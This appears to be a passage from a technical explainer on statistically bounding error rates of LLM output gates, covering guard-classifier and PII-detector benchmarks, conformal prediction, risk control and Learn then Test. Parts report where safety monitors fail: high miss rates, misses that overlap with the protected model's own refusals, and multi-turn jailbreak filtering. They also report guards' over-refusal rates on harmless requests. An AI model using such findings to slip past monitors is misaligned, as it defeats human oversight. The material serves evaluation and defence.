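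A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold either, because it averages over the whole range of scores. OpenAI tested another check from its toolkit on 4,000 conversations, half of them bad. The default checker model had an AUROC of 0.928, yet it caught none of the bad conversations when the false refusal rate was held to 1%. This can happen when more than 1% of the good conversations tie for the highest score, since every threshold then flags either too many good conversations or nothing.

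Error rates have to be counted from decisions at the threshold actually used. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examines published results for 21 classifiers that use text similarity to find unsafe agent behavior. One classifier produced only two scores, and at a threshold of 0.5 it wrongly flagged 23 of 1,500 safe cases, or 1.5%. The published code had no entry for exactly 0.5, so it interpolated between 1.5% and 100% and gave a false refusal rate of 50%. Direct counting changed the false refusal rate for 19 of the 21 classifiers but did not change AUROC, which does not depend on a particular threshold.

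Kotte compared six confidence scores on eight datasets with six open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. In the table, "error" is the share of wrong answers for question-answering and multiple-choice tasks, and one minus F1 for extraction tasks. F1 falls when items are missing or invented.

| Task | Average confidence | Average error | Best score | AUROC of best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news | 88% | 36% | self-consistency | 0.71 |
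| Names in Wikipedia | 88% | 54% | self-consistency | 0.72 |
| Names in social media | 85% | 48% | self-consistency | 0.65 |
| Trivia questions | 81% | 44% | self-consistency | 0.82 |
| Google search questions | 81% | 80% | self-consistency | 0.81 |
| Multiple choice, science | 82% | 52% | self-consistency | 0.60 |
| Multiple choice, humanities | 74% | 33% | self-consistency | 0.67 |
| JSON extraction | 97% | 3% | token margin | 0.82 |

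Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97% while error ranged from 3% to 80%, so readers could not tell from average confidence which task had a high error rate. The token margin, best on JSON, was close to useless on the other tasks, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.62. Semantic entropy did no better, but Kotte's version grouped only answers that matched exactly, which discards most of the method's advantage.

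The models are small or date from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the strongest current systems. The ranking results will probably stay valid for longer. On the Google search questions, self-consistency, the best score, usually ranked a right answer above a wrong one. But four in five answers were wrong, so a gate would have to reject most answers for the ones it passed to be mostly right.

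### Benchmarks of personal-data detection

Presidio's measured miss rate depends heavily on the test and the kind of data. In *REDACT* (2026), it missed 93% of highly sensitive details, compared with 26% for GPT-4.1 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also missed 98% of partial mentions and 93% of obfuscated ones. In *PIIBench* (2026), it missed 87%, but a detection counted only if its type, start and end were all correct, so marking only "Smith" in "Jane Smith" would count as a miss.

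Presidio missed far less in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), where versions of it found 75–78% of the personal data in tutoring texts. Only about a quarter of what they flagged was personal data, because numbers in mathematics look like identifiers. Masking every match would therefore also remove numbers that the exercises need.

For each detector and type of data, Hsu and Berlin capped the false refusal rate by choosing the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured the miss rate at that threshold on two synthetic test sets, scoring the same outputs separately against the original labels and against labels that GPT-5 Mini assigned using Hsu and Berlin's written definitions.

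| Type of data | Miss rate of Hsu and Berlin's detector: new labels / original labels | Miss rate of NVIDIA's GLiNER: new labels / original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.1% / 0.0% | 1.7% / 1.7% |
| Credit card number | 2.4% / 4.5% | 31.5% / 42.7% |
| Social security number | 7.7% / 76.3% | 50.6% / 87.4% |
| IP address | 1.4% / 0.1% | 27.9% / 0.5% |

Changing only the labels moved one detector's miss rate for social security numbers by 69 percentage points. The original labels often count a string of characters without evidence in the text of what it is. For example, they mark "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. The new labels require such evidence. For IP addresses, however, the new labels are broader because they include addresses inside web links, which the original labels exclude.

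Hsu and Berlin trained their detector on the new kind of label, which gives it an advantage when scored against those labels, but it also had the lowest miss rate in 9 of 14 comparisons under the original labels. When two LLMs reviewed a sample of the disputed cases from the test set with passport numbers, they agreed with the new labels only 68% and 72% of the time. A buyer therefore needs to decide what counts as a disclosure before comparing detectors. The false refusal rates also come from real conversations and the miss rates from synthetic text, so the two rates describe different populations.

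### Benchmarks of guard classifiers and grounding checks

Guard classifiers miss many harmful requests and responses on difficult test sets. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 and its successor, Llama Guard 4, each missed about 37% of harmful requests and about 47% of harmful responses. Pooled figures like these hide large differences between datasets. Llama Guard 3's F1 score on responses was 85 out of 100 for one dataset and 45 for another.

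Many guards return a verdict without a numerical threshold, but Qwen3Guard has "strict" and "loose" settings that serve a similar purpose. It labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and controversial text is blocked under the strict setting but allowed under the loose one. In *RealGuard*, the 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 81.1 on responses with the strict setting and 78.8 with the loose setting. Neither score measures the false refusal rate, which a user would need to choose between the settings.

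False refusal rates depend just as much on the test. Variants of the guard in *PGuard* (2026) blocked 3.7–5.1% of ordinary harmless text requests, but 6.1–15.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest and OR-Bench, which resemble harmful ones. *Membrane* (2026) reports that the guards WildGuard and GuardReasoner had low false refusal rates on XSTest but refused roughly three quarters of the hardest part of OR-Bench. Llama Guard 3 refused the fewest of those hard requests, but it also blocked the fewest plainly harmful prompts in XSTest.

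False refusal rates vary most between guards in specialised fields. On one legal dataset in *Poly-Guard* (2025), the rate was 90% for Llama Guard 2, 63% for Llama Guard 4 and 11% for Amazon's Bedrock guardrail. The original Llama Guard and two versions of Google's ShieldGemma had a rate of zero, but so would a guard that never flags anything. In a comparison made with NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis therefore reports both the share of unsafe content caught and the share of safe content allowed.

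OpenAI tested its grounding check on 300 statements about three companies, half of them unsupported by the companies' financial filings. The documentation gives precision P at a fixed recall R. Because there are as many supported statements as unsupported ones, the false refusal rate is R × (1/P − 1). The default checker, GPT-4.1 mini, has a precision of 78.9% at a recall of 95%, so it misses 5% of unsupported statements and wrongly flags about 25% of supported ones.

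That precision depends on half the statements being bad. If 2% were bad, only about 7% of the same check's flags would be correct.

The false refusal rate also rises with the size of the document store. At the same recall, it works out at 17% with 1 megabyte of documents and 37% with 105 megabytes, presumably because the search returns more passages that look relevant but are not. A company that tests the check on a handful of documents and then connects its whole archive should expect the check to perform worse.

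### Combining several checks

A guardrail often runs several checks and rejects an output if it fails any of them. Suppose five checks each wrongly reject 2% of good outputs. If their mistakes are independent, a good output passes all five with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the guardrail rejects the other 9.6%. The false rejection rate is highest, at 5 × 2% = 10%, when no two checks reject the same good output, and lowest, at 2%, when all five reject the same ones. For the refund system with 9,800 good outputs, that is between 196 and 980 false refusals.

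The same ceiling applies to Hsu and Berlin's thresholds, which allow false flags in 0.1% of conversations for each type of data. A detector that looks for all twelve types could therefore wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations.

Real checks overlap in the requests they reject. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured false refusals for six safeguards, one of them a prompt that primes the LLM to refuse. On 400 harmless OR-Bench requests, the false refusal rate was 86% with that prompt alone and 88% with all six safeguards together. On a milder set of 100 harmless requests, the rate was 39% with the prompt alone and 56% with all six (95% confidence interval 46% to 65%).

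Overlap between checks limits the damage from false refusals but weakens protection against misses. Two independent checks that each miss 20% of faults would together miss 4%. If they tend to miss the same cases, they may together miss up to 20%. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found this kind of overlap between a guard and the LLM it protects. Among mildly worded harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 3.4 times as large a share of those that Qwen3-32B refused as of those it answered. For another guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, the two shares were about equal. Multiplying the guard's miss rate by the LLM's would therefore badly overestimate the protection from Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3-32B together. The combined miss rate can only be measured by testing the whole stack.

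### What a tuned threshold leaves uncertain

Teams commonly choose a threshold by trying several on a labelled validation sample and keeping the one that works best. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) illustrates two such rules with 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The first minimizes the sum of the miss rate and the false refusal rate, giving the two equal weight. The second sets the threshold at the lowest score among the known harmful texts, so that the gate misses none of them.

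The true miss rate may be above zero even with no misses among those 100 texts, because the next harmful text could score lower than any in the sample. If the true rate at a given threshold were 3%, a random sample of 100 harmful texts would still contain no misses about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

A target such as "at most 5% of accepted outputs are bad" has the same weakness. If the true error rate among accepted outputs is 8% at some threshold, a sample of 100 accepted outputs still has an 18% chance of containing five or fewer bad ones, which would make the threshold appear to meet the target. If the true rate is 6%, the chance is 44%.

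Trying many thresholds makes this worse, because the search tends to select one whose measured rate is low by chance. If ten gates all have a true rate of 8% and each is tested on its own sample of 100, there is an 86% chance that at least one appears to meet the target. The effect is smaller but still present for neighboring thresholds tested on one sample, because they share most of their outputs.

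Kotte tuned thresholds for three confidence scores in this way, with a target of 10% error. The gates rejected about 85% of outputs on average, but their error rate on test data still exceeded the target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. That failure rate may be acceptable, but the tuning procedure didn't guarantee it. To get a limit on the error rate instead of an estimate, a team has to set the threshold more strictly than the sample alone suggests, by a margin that accounts for the sample's size and the search over thresholds.

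## Theorems that bound a gate's error rate

The size of that margin depends on the kind of limit the team wants. The simplest theorems that supply such a limit come from conformal prediction, which uses only the order of the scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) traces the method to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues in the late 1990s.

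### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the refund shop has 99 replies that its reviewers marked as good, each with a doubt score from the finished scorer. The shop wants a threshold at which the gate rejects at most 10% of good replies.

If a new good reply is exchangeable with the other 99, every ordering of the 100 scores is equally probable. Leaving ties aside, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from lowest to highest, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. This happens exactly when it lies below the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. If the shop sets its threshold there, the gate accepts a new good reply with probability 0.90.

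The rule sorts the n calibration scores, and the gate accepts any score no higher than the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that the chance of acceptance is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For n = 99 and α = 0.10, without ties, the bounds are 0.90 and 0.91, and the exact chance is 0.90 because 0.90 × 100 is a whole number.

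The conformal rule differs only slightly from a naive one. With 100 calibration scores, a naive rule would take the 90th smallest as the threshold and accept a new good reply with probability 90/101, or 89.1%. The conformal rule takes the 91st, which gives 90.1%. The calibration set needs a minimum size because the threshold's rank can't exceed the number of scores. A limit of 10% requires at least 9 good examples, and a limit of 1% requires at least 99. With fewer, the only threshold that meets the limit is one that accepts everything.

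(The word "split" means that the scorer and the threshold come from separate data. An older version, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both, but it refits the model for every possible answer to every new case, which is hopeless for an LLM.)

The proof does not depend on how good the scorer is. If the doubt scores were random numbers, the gate would still accept 90% of good replies, but it would also accept 90% of bad ones. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the method as typically most effective when the user already has a model that works well for the problem. Angelopoulos and Bates calibrated a filter for toxic comments on harmless comments alone, with a 10% limit on false refusals, and it caught 70% of the toxic ones. The theorem guarantees the 10% limit but not the 70% catch rate, which was measured and could have been different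 with another scorer.

To bound the miss rate, the shop calibrates on bad replies and counts up from the smallest doubt score. With 99 bad replies, it accepts only replies that score below the 10th smallest, so a new bad reply is accepted with probability 10/100. If 2% of replies are bad, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 to collect 99 bad ones. Staff could write false replies instead, but the guarantee would then cover only replies like the ones they write.

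*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies this approach to attackers who work towards a jailbreak over several turns. Its calibration set contains only malicious conversations, each labelled with the last turn at which the filter could still stop it in time. The filter updates a score after every turn and halts the conversation when the score crosses the threshold. If the chosen level is 90%, the filter has at least a 90% chance of halting a new malicious conversation before the user sees an unsafe answer. Only whole conversations have to be exchangeable, so an attacker may adapt from one turn to the next. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could achieve exchangeability by hiring randomly selected teams to attack the model. This is realistic, but the guarantee then covers only attackers like those hired.

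Conformal prediction more commonly produces a set of answers that probably contains the correct one. For the British invoice, the model gave 4 March a probability of about 56% and 3 April about 44%. If a date's score is one minus its probability, the two dates score 0.44 and 0.56. The accounts department scores the *correct* date on 99 past invoices and takes the 90th smallest score as its threshold. If the threshold is 0.60, both dates fall below it and enter the set, so someone should look at the invoice. If it is 0.50, the set contains only 4 March and omits the correct date, 3 April. Over many calibration sets and invoices, the set omits the correct date at most 10% of the time.

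If a gate accepts a record whenever its set contains a single answer, the theorem implies that at most 10% of all records are both accepted and wrong, because a wrong record is accepted only when its set misses the correct answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that 90% of accepted records are right. If only 30% of records yield a single answer, up to a third of the accepted records could be wrong.

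### Conformal p-values and ties

Ranks also give a number for each new output. The *conformal p-value* is

(1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme as the new score) ÷ (n + 1).

If four of the 99 good replies have a doubt score at least as high as the kettle message's, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. A gate that rejects every output with a p-value of at most 0.10 is the same gate as before. A p-value that low means at most nine calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, so the new score is above the 90th smallest.

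The added 1 counts the new score itself. Without it, a reply more doubtful than all 99 others would have a p-value of zero, even though a new good reply is the most doubtful of the hundred 1% of the time. The p-value measures how often a good reply looks at least this doubtful. It isn't the probability that the reply is good, and its calculation uses no bad replies.

Ties between scores can make the gate accept more good replies than the guarantee requires. They are common because many scores take only a few values, such as the six severity levels in Amazon's service. Suppose 80% of good replies have a doubt score of 0 and the other 20% have 0.1. The 90th smallest of 99 scores is then almost certainly 0.1, so the gate accepts every good reply instead of 90% of them. The limit on false refusals still holds, but the gate lets through more bad replies than it had to. Angelopoulos and colleagues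 show in their textbook that the acceptance rate for good replies exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Breaking ties at random removes the excess, but two identical replies can then get different verdicts.

If a programmer coded the gate in this example to also reject scores *equal* to the threshold, it would refuse about 20% of good replies and exceed the 10% limit.

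### Conformal risk control

A rank argument applies to faults that are either present or absent, but some faults vary in size. An invoice record with one of its four fields wrong is less bad than one with all four wrong. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos et al.) extends the argument to any loss that has a known maximum and never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. For a gate, the loss can be the size of the fault if the gate accepts the output and 0 if it rejects it. Tightening the gate can only change some of these losses to 0, so the loss never rises.

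If the losses lie between 0 and 1, the rule is to choose the most lenient threshold at which

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ is the loss on calibration case i. With n = 199 and α = 0.05, the sum plus 1 may be at most 200 × 0.05 = 10, so the calibration losses may add up to at most 9. That could be nine bad replies that the gate accepts, or 36 accepted invoice records with one wrong field in four.

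The proof starts by assuming that the shop already knows the new case's loss. The shop then has 200 losses and picks the most lenient threshold at which they total at most 10. This threshold doesn't depend on which of the 200 cases is the new one. By exchangeability, the new case's expected loss is the average of all 200 losses, which is at most 0.05. In reality the new loss is unknown, so the rule sets it to its maximum of 1, and the other 199 losses can total at most 9. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the hypothetical one, and a stricter threshold can't raise the loss.

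If the loss is 1 when the gate accepts a bad reply and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the overall error rate. If 20% of the shop's replies are bad, the 199 calibration cases contain about 40 bad ones, and the gate has to stop about 31 of them. If only 2% are bad, there are about four, and the rule lets the gate accept everything. Calibrating on bad replies alone turns the same formula into a limit on the miss rate. With 99 bad replies and α = 0.10, the gate may accept at most nine, as in the rank argument.

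If the maximum loss is some other number, that number replaces the 1. Suppose a wrong refund can cost the shop up to £200 and the shop wants to lose at most £2 per reply on average. With 199 cases, the losses can total at most 200 × £2 − £200 = £200.

The correction makes the gate only slightly stricter than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for independent cases and losses without ties, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), provided the target is low enough to force some rejections. For the shop's 199 cases, the expected loss is between 4% and 5%.

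The condition that the loss never rises excludes the most useful of the four rates, the delivered error rate. Take the five answers from the previous section, with right answers at confidence scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 and wrong ones at 0.96 and 0.90. A gate that accepts scores of 0.95 or higher delivers four answers, one of them wrong, for an error rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.96 removes a right answer, and the rate rises to 33%. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses that violate the condition, for which their rule gives an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, however low the target. They also give a valid repair, which replaces each loss with the largest value it takes at any stricter threshold, but this makes the gate very strict unless the original loss nearly met the condition.

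### Average and high-probability guarantees

The bounds so far hold on average over calibration sets, but the shop has only one set and uses its threshold for months. If that set happens to be unrepresentative, the gate will check every reply in those months against a poorly set threshold.

The spread is easy to calculate if the cases are independent and the scores have no ties. Only the order of the scores matters, so we can treat them as random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The gate's true coverage (the share of all future good replies it would accept) then has the same distribution as the 90th smallest of 99 such numbers. This is the Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 101), or about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a gate that rejects more than 10% of good replies, and about 6% give one that rejects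 more than 15%.

More calibration data narrows the spread. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point, and coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, who recommend that size for most purposes. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar spread on real data. They set a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels that a medical image model misses, calibrated on 1,000 images, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Some of that spread comes from the test sets, which had only 781 images each.

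An average guarantee suits a company that calibrates separate gates for a thousand shops and cares about the total. A single shop would rather have a high-probability guarantee, which allows only a small chance δ that its own gate exceeds the limit. With 99 good replies, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, the shop can get this guarantee by setting its threshold at the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th. The chance that the gate rejects more than 10% of good replies is then about 6%, compared with about 12% at the 93rd score. The higher threshold lowers the average rejection rate for good replies to 6%, but the gate also stops fewer bad ones.

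The average guarantee requires only exchangeability, but the stronger, high-probability guarantee requires independent draws from one source. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook that the distribution of the calibration scores has to converge to the true distribution as the number of scores grows, and exchangeability alone doesn't ensure that.

### Learn then Test

For the delivered error rate, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The version most useful for a gate works as follows:

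1. Before looking at the calibration data, list the candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient.
2. At the first threshold, assume the worst, namely that the true delivered error rate is above α. Count the accepted calibration outputs, m, and the bad ones among them, k. Then calculate the probability of k or fewer bad outputs out of m if the rate were exactly α.
3. If this probability is at most δ, certify the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise, stop.
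4. Use any certified threshold, normally the most lenient.

The probability in step 2 is an exact binomial sum that serves as a p-value. If none of the m accepted outputs is bad, it equals (1 − α)ᵐ. With α = 0.05 and 45 accepted calibration outputs, this is 0.95⁴⁵ = 0.099. A gate with a true error rate of 5% or more would produce a sample with no bad outputs less than 10% of the time, so this sample shows a rate below 5% with δ = 0.10. With 44 outputs, the probability is 0.105, which exceeds δ. One bad output raises the required number to 77, and two raise it to 105.

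Here is a full run for the refund shop, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10. The gate accepts an output if its doubt score is at or below the threshold.

| Threshold | Accepted | Bad among accepted | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 0 | 0.046 | certify |
| 0.10 | 120 | 1 | 0.016 | certify |
| 0.15 | 200 | 5 | 0.062 | certify |
| 0.20 | 260 | 10 | 0.245 | stop |
| 0.25 | 340 | 10 | (0.045) | not tested |

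The shop uses 0.15. At 0.20, the measured error rate is 3.8%, but a gate with a true rate of 5% would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. The threshold of 0.25 would pass if the shop tested it alone, but it stays uncertified because the procedure has already stopped.

That stopping rule makes repeated testing safe. Consider the first threshold on the list whose true error rate is above 5%. The procedure can't certify this threshold or any later one unless this one passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. The shop can therefore test as many thresholds as it likes without lowering δ. The usual alternative, a Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. For 100 thresholds, each would have to pass at 0.001, which takes 135 accepted outputs without an error instead of 45.

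The shop has to fix the order in which it tests thresholds in advance, and a poor order can leave it with nothing certified. If it starts with the strictest thresholds, they may accept only 20 calibration outputs, too few to pass at these levels even if all 20 are good, and the procedure then stops. In an image classification test, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 examples. A shop could also use a separate batch of replies to choose a starting threshold. If no threshold passes, the shop has no certified gate.

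The procedure also reduces labeling work. Because it tests thresholds from strict to lenient, reviewers only have to label the replies that the tested thresholds accept. In the run above, they could stop after 260 replies without reading the most doubtful ones.

*Learn then Test* also handles several limits at once. For each threshold, the team calculates a p-value for every limit and uses the largest. The shop claimed at the beginning that at most 1% of accepted replies contradict the returns policy and that the gate accepts at least 80% of replies, with at most a 5% chance that this claim is wrong. Suppose the gate accepts 830 of 1,000 calibration replies, and 3 of those 830 are bad. The p-value is 0.034 for the error limit and about 0.01 for the acceptance limit. The larger is below 0.05, so the threshold passes, but it would fail with a fourth bad reply.

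MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example from an open-source library, sets three limits for a judge model that looks for unsupported answers. The judge has two thresholds and abstains when its score falls between them. At least 85% of its "supported" verdicts and 80% of its "unsupported" verdicts must be right, and it may abstain on at most 20% of answers. The certified pair of thresholds led to abstention on 7.7% of test answers, and 88.0% of the "unsupported" verdicts were right. A naive search for the thresholds that worked best on the calibration data chose never to abstain, and 81.6% of the same verdicts were right. The naive thresholds thus met all three limits as well, without any abstention. What the shop would buy with the 7.7% is protection against a less lucky draw. (The judge's scores are random numbers that MAPIE generated for the demonstration, so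 the figures don't describe any real judge.)

For LLM judges that compare answers, *SCOPE* (2026) similarly calibrates a threshold to limit the error rate among accepted verdicts. It accepts a verdict only if the uncertainty score is at or below that threshold.

### Guarantees across several stages

Many systems pass an output through several models in turn, and a guarantee for each stage doesn't give the same guarantee for the whole chain. Failures can add up across stages, so three stages that each succeed 90% of the time may all succeed only 70% of the time. One solution is to limit each stage's failure rate to 3.3%, so that the total can't exceed 10%. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, proposes another, which takes the highest of the stages' scores for each calibration example and uses the rank rule to set one threshold on these maxima. Every stage's score is below the threshold exactly when the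 highest score is, so the ordinary theorem applies to the whole chain. This works best if the stages' scores are on comparable scales, since otherwise the highest score nearly always comes from the same stage.

The theorem is sound, but Kotte's experiment supports it less than it seems to. On a chain of models that finds names in news text, links them to a knowledge base and assigns a type, PASC reached 96.4% joint coverage for a 90% target, against 93.4% for the divided limit and 86.5% for separate calibration. But the scores measure each model's confidence in its own prediction and don't use the true labels, so "covered" means that the chain was confident enough to pass, and the 96.4% is an acceptance rate. PASC also missed an 80% target, reaching only 76.6%, probably because the calibration and test texts were not exchangeable. At a 95% target, first-stage coverage was 90.6% on the actual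 split but averaged 95.0% when Kotte pooled and reshuffled the texts. A team that cares only about the end result can avoid most of these problems by labelling final outputs and calibrating the whole chain as one model.

Stages can also be alternatives to one another. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a cheap judge model gives the verdict if it is confident enough, and otherwise a stronger model takes over. The method guarantees a minimum level of agreement with human judgement. If at most 5% of the verdicts delivered at each stage are wrong, at most 5% of the cascade's verdicts are wrong, because its error rate is a weighted average of the stages' rates. The stronger judge's error rate has to be estimated on cases the cheaper one escalated, which are harder than average. *SAFER* (2025) uses two successive steps for open-ended questions. It first calibrates how it samples candidate answers,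 with the option to abstain, and then calibrates a filter that removes unreliable candidates. If two such steps each fail at most 5% of the time, the combined failure rate is at most 10%.

### Bounding the worst cases

A limit on the average loss can allow rare, large losses. If one gate leads the shop to overpay every customer by £1 and another leads it to overpay one customer in a hundred by £100, the average loss is £1 for both. A team can instead limit a quantile, for example by requiring that at most 5% of replies cost more than £20. Conformal risk control can enforce this limit because exceeding £20 is a yes-or-no loss. But the second gate passes this test, since 99% of its replies cost nothing. A better measure is the average loss over the worst 5% of replies, known in finance as conditional value at risk. It is £1 for the first gate and £20 for the second. To bound it with high probability,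 statisticians use the calibration set to make a cautious estimate of the whole distribution of losses, then average its upper end. Only 50 of 1,000 calibration cases fall into the worst 5%, so the bound is looser than one on the mean, and it still requires a known maximum loss. If an automatic scorer measures the losses, the bound applies to its scores. A limit on harm as people judge it requires human ratings in the calibration set.

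### Which theorem bounds which rate

The theorem also determines which changes a guarantee still holds under. If bad replies of the same kind become more common, limits on the miss rate and the false refusal rate still hold, but limits on the overall and delivered error rates may fail. Methods that reweight old cases or keep adjusting the threshold can relax some of the assumptions below.

| Error rate | Theorem | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Labels needed |
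|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refusal rate | split conformal prediction on good outputs | average, or high-probability with a more cautious rank | good outputs are exchangeable (independent for high probability) | good outputs only |
| Miss rate | split conformal prediction on bad outputs | average, or high-probability with a more cautious rank | bad outputs are exchangeable (independent for high probability) | bad outputs only, often the hardest to find |
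| Overall error rate | conformal risk control | average | all outputs are exchangeable; the loss has a maximum and never rises as the gate gets stricter | a random sample of all outputs |
| Delivered error rate | *Learn then Test* with a fixed order | high-probability | outputs are independent; the order of tests is set in advance | the sampled outputs that the tested thresholds accept |

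## Theorems on what a gate cannot guarantee

A gate that meets one of these limits may still have to reject most outputs. The number it must reject depends mainly on how often the model is wrong.

### The minimum abstention rate

Suppose a model gets 240 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and the target is for at most 10% of delivered outputs to be wrong. The best possible gate rejects only wrong outputs. It must reject at least 156 of them to meet the target, which leaves 84 wrong outputs among the 844 delivered, just under 10%. Rejecting only 155 would leave the rate just over 10%.

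In general, let μ be the model's error rate, α the limit on the delivered error rate and a the share of outputs that the gate withholds. Wrong outputs that the gate accepts make up at most α(1 − a) of all outputs, and wrong outputs that it withholds make up at most a. Together they include every error, so μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a. Rearranging gives

a ≥ (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α).

For μ = 0.24 and α = 0.10, this is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. The 24% comes from Kotte's comparison of confidence scores, where it was the error rate of the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, at finding names in news text. No better scorer, theorem or calibration set can lower the minimum, because the derivation uses nothing except the two error rates. A team can therefore find out whether a target is realistic by measuring μ before it calibrates anything. (If the 24% is an estimate from 1,000 outputs, sampling error matters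 too. By Kotte's formula, the team can be 95% confident only that the minimum is at least 11.3%.)

Real gates have to withhold more than the minimum because they also reject correct outputs. If a share r of the withheld outputs is wrong, a gate that just meets the limit withholds (μ − α)/(r − α) of all outputs. This is the minimum of 15.6% when every withheld output is wrong (r = 1), and it rises to 35% when only half are. If the score is useless, r equals the model's error rate of 24% and the formula gives 100%. The gate then has to withhold everything to meet the limit, because random rejection leaves the error rate among delivered outputs unchanged.

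The minimum share of outputs a gate must withhold is also higher when outputs are only partly wrong, because withholding each one removes less error. The largest possible loss, M, replaces the 1 in the formula. Suppose invoice records never have more than one wrong field in four, so M = 0.25, and their average loss is 12%. To reduce the average to 10%, the gate must withhold at least 0.02/0.15, or 13.3%, of the records. If M were 1, the minimum would be 2.2%.

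### How many gates could be certified

Kotte used the six models and eight datasets from the comparison of confidence scores to test how often a gate can be certified in practice. Each of the 716 configurations combined a model, a dataset, a confidence score and a target of 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% error among accepted outputs. Kotte calibrated on 60% of each dataset and tested on the rest. The procedure tested thresholds from strict to lenient, as in *Learn then Test*, with δ = 0.10, and used three bounds to decide whether a threshold passed.

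The middle columns of the table, calculated from the formulas for these bounds, show how many accepted calibration outputs each bound requires to certify a target when none of those outputs contains an error.

| Bound | Outputs needed for 10% | Outputs needed for 5% | Configurations certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 150 | 600 | 51 (7.1%) |
| Empirical Bernstein | 71 | 141 | 72 (10.1%) |
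| Betting | 49 | 95 | 80 (11.2%) |

All three turn a measured error rate into a cautious upper limit, but they use different amounts of information. Hoeffding's bound adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/2n), where n is the number of accepted calibration outputs. This margin assumes the losses vary as much as possible. The empirical Bernstein bound uses their measured variance, σ², and adds √(2σ² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)). On the JSON extraction task, the average loss was 3.3% and the variance only 0.007. With 360 calibration cases, Hoeffding's upper limit is 9.8% and Bernstein's is 6.3%, so only Bernstein's leaves much room below a 10% target.

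The betting method starts with £1 and bets that the error rate is below α. Each accepted output multiplies the money by 1 + κ(α − r), where r is the loss on that output and κ is the size of the bet. κ lies between 0 and 0.5 and depends only on earlier outputs. If the true error rate is α or higher, no such strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching £1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.10, a threshold therefore passes if the money reaches £10. The method does better than the fixed formulas because its bets adjust to the observed losses. Its advantage was largest when data were scarce. With only 10% of each dataset used for calibration, it certified 4.2% of configurations, against 1.9% for Bernstein and 1.1% for Hoeffding.

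The totals are low partly because the bounds are cautious. An exact binomial test needs only 22 error-free outputs for a 10% target and 45 for 5%, but it works only for yes-or-no losses, and the extraction tasks had partial losses. Over five random splits of the data, one of the 409 configurations certified by betting exceeded its target on the test data, while the guarantee allows about 10% to do so. Kotte also tried a tighter valid bound, which had 6 violations in 479 certifications.

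The main obstacle, though, was the models' error rate. Betting certified 72 of the 88 configurations in which losses varied little, a pattern typical of JSON extraction, but only 8 of the other 628. On tasks other than JSON extraction, average error ranged from 33% to 80%, so meeting a 10% target required withholding at least 26% of outputs on the easiest task and 78% on the hardest, even with perfect ranking. The confidence scores ranked outputs only moderately well, so the real figures were much higher and few accepted outputs remained for certification.

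The multiple-choice humanities questions show how these problems combine. The calibration set had 240 questions, of which an average model answered about 160 correctly. To certify an error rate of at most 10% with Hoeffding's bound, the gate would have had to accept at least 150 of those 160 correct answers and no wrong ones. A 5% target needed 600 accepted answers, more than the set contained, so even a perfect model would have failed.

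(JSON extraction may also look easier than it is. Kotte generated those tasks from templates and notes that their regularity may explain some of the success.)

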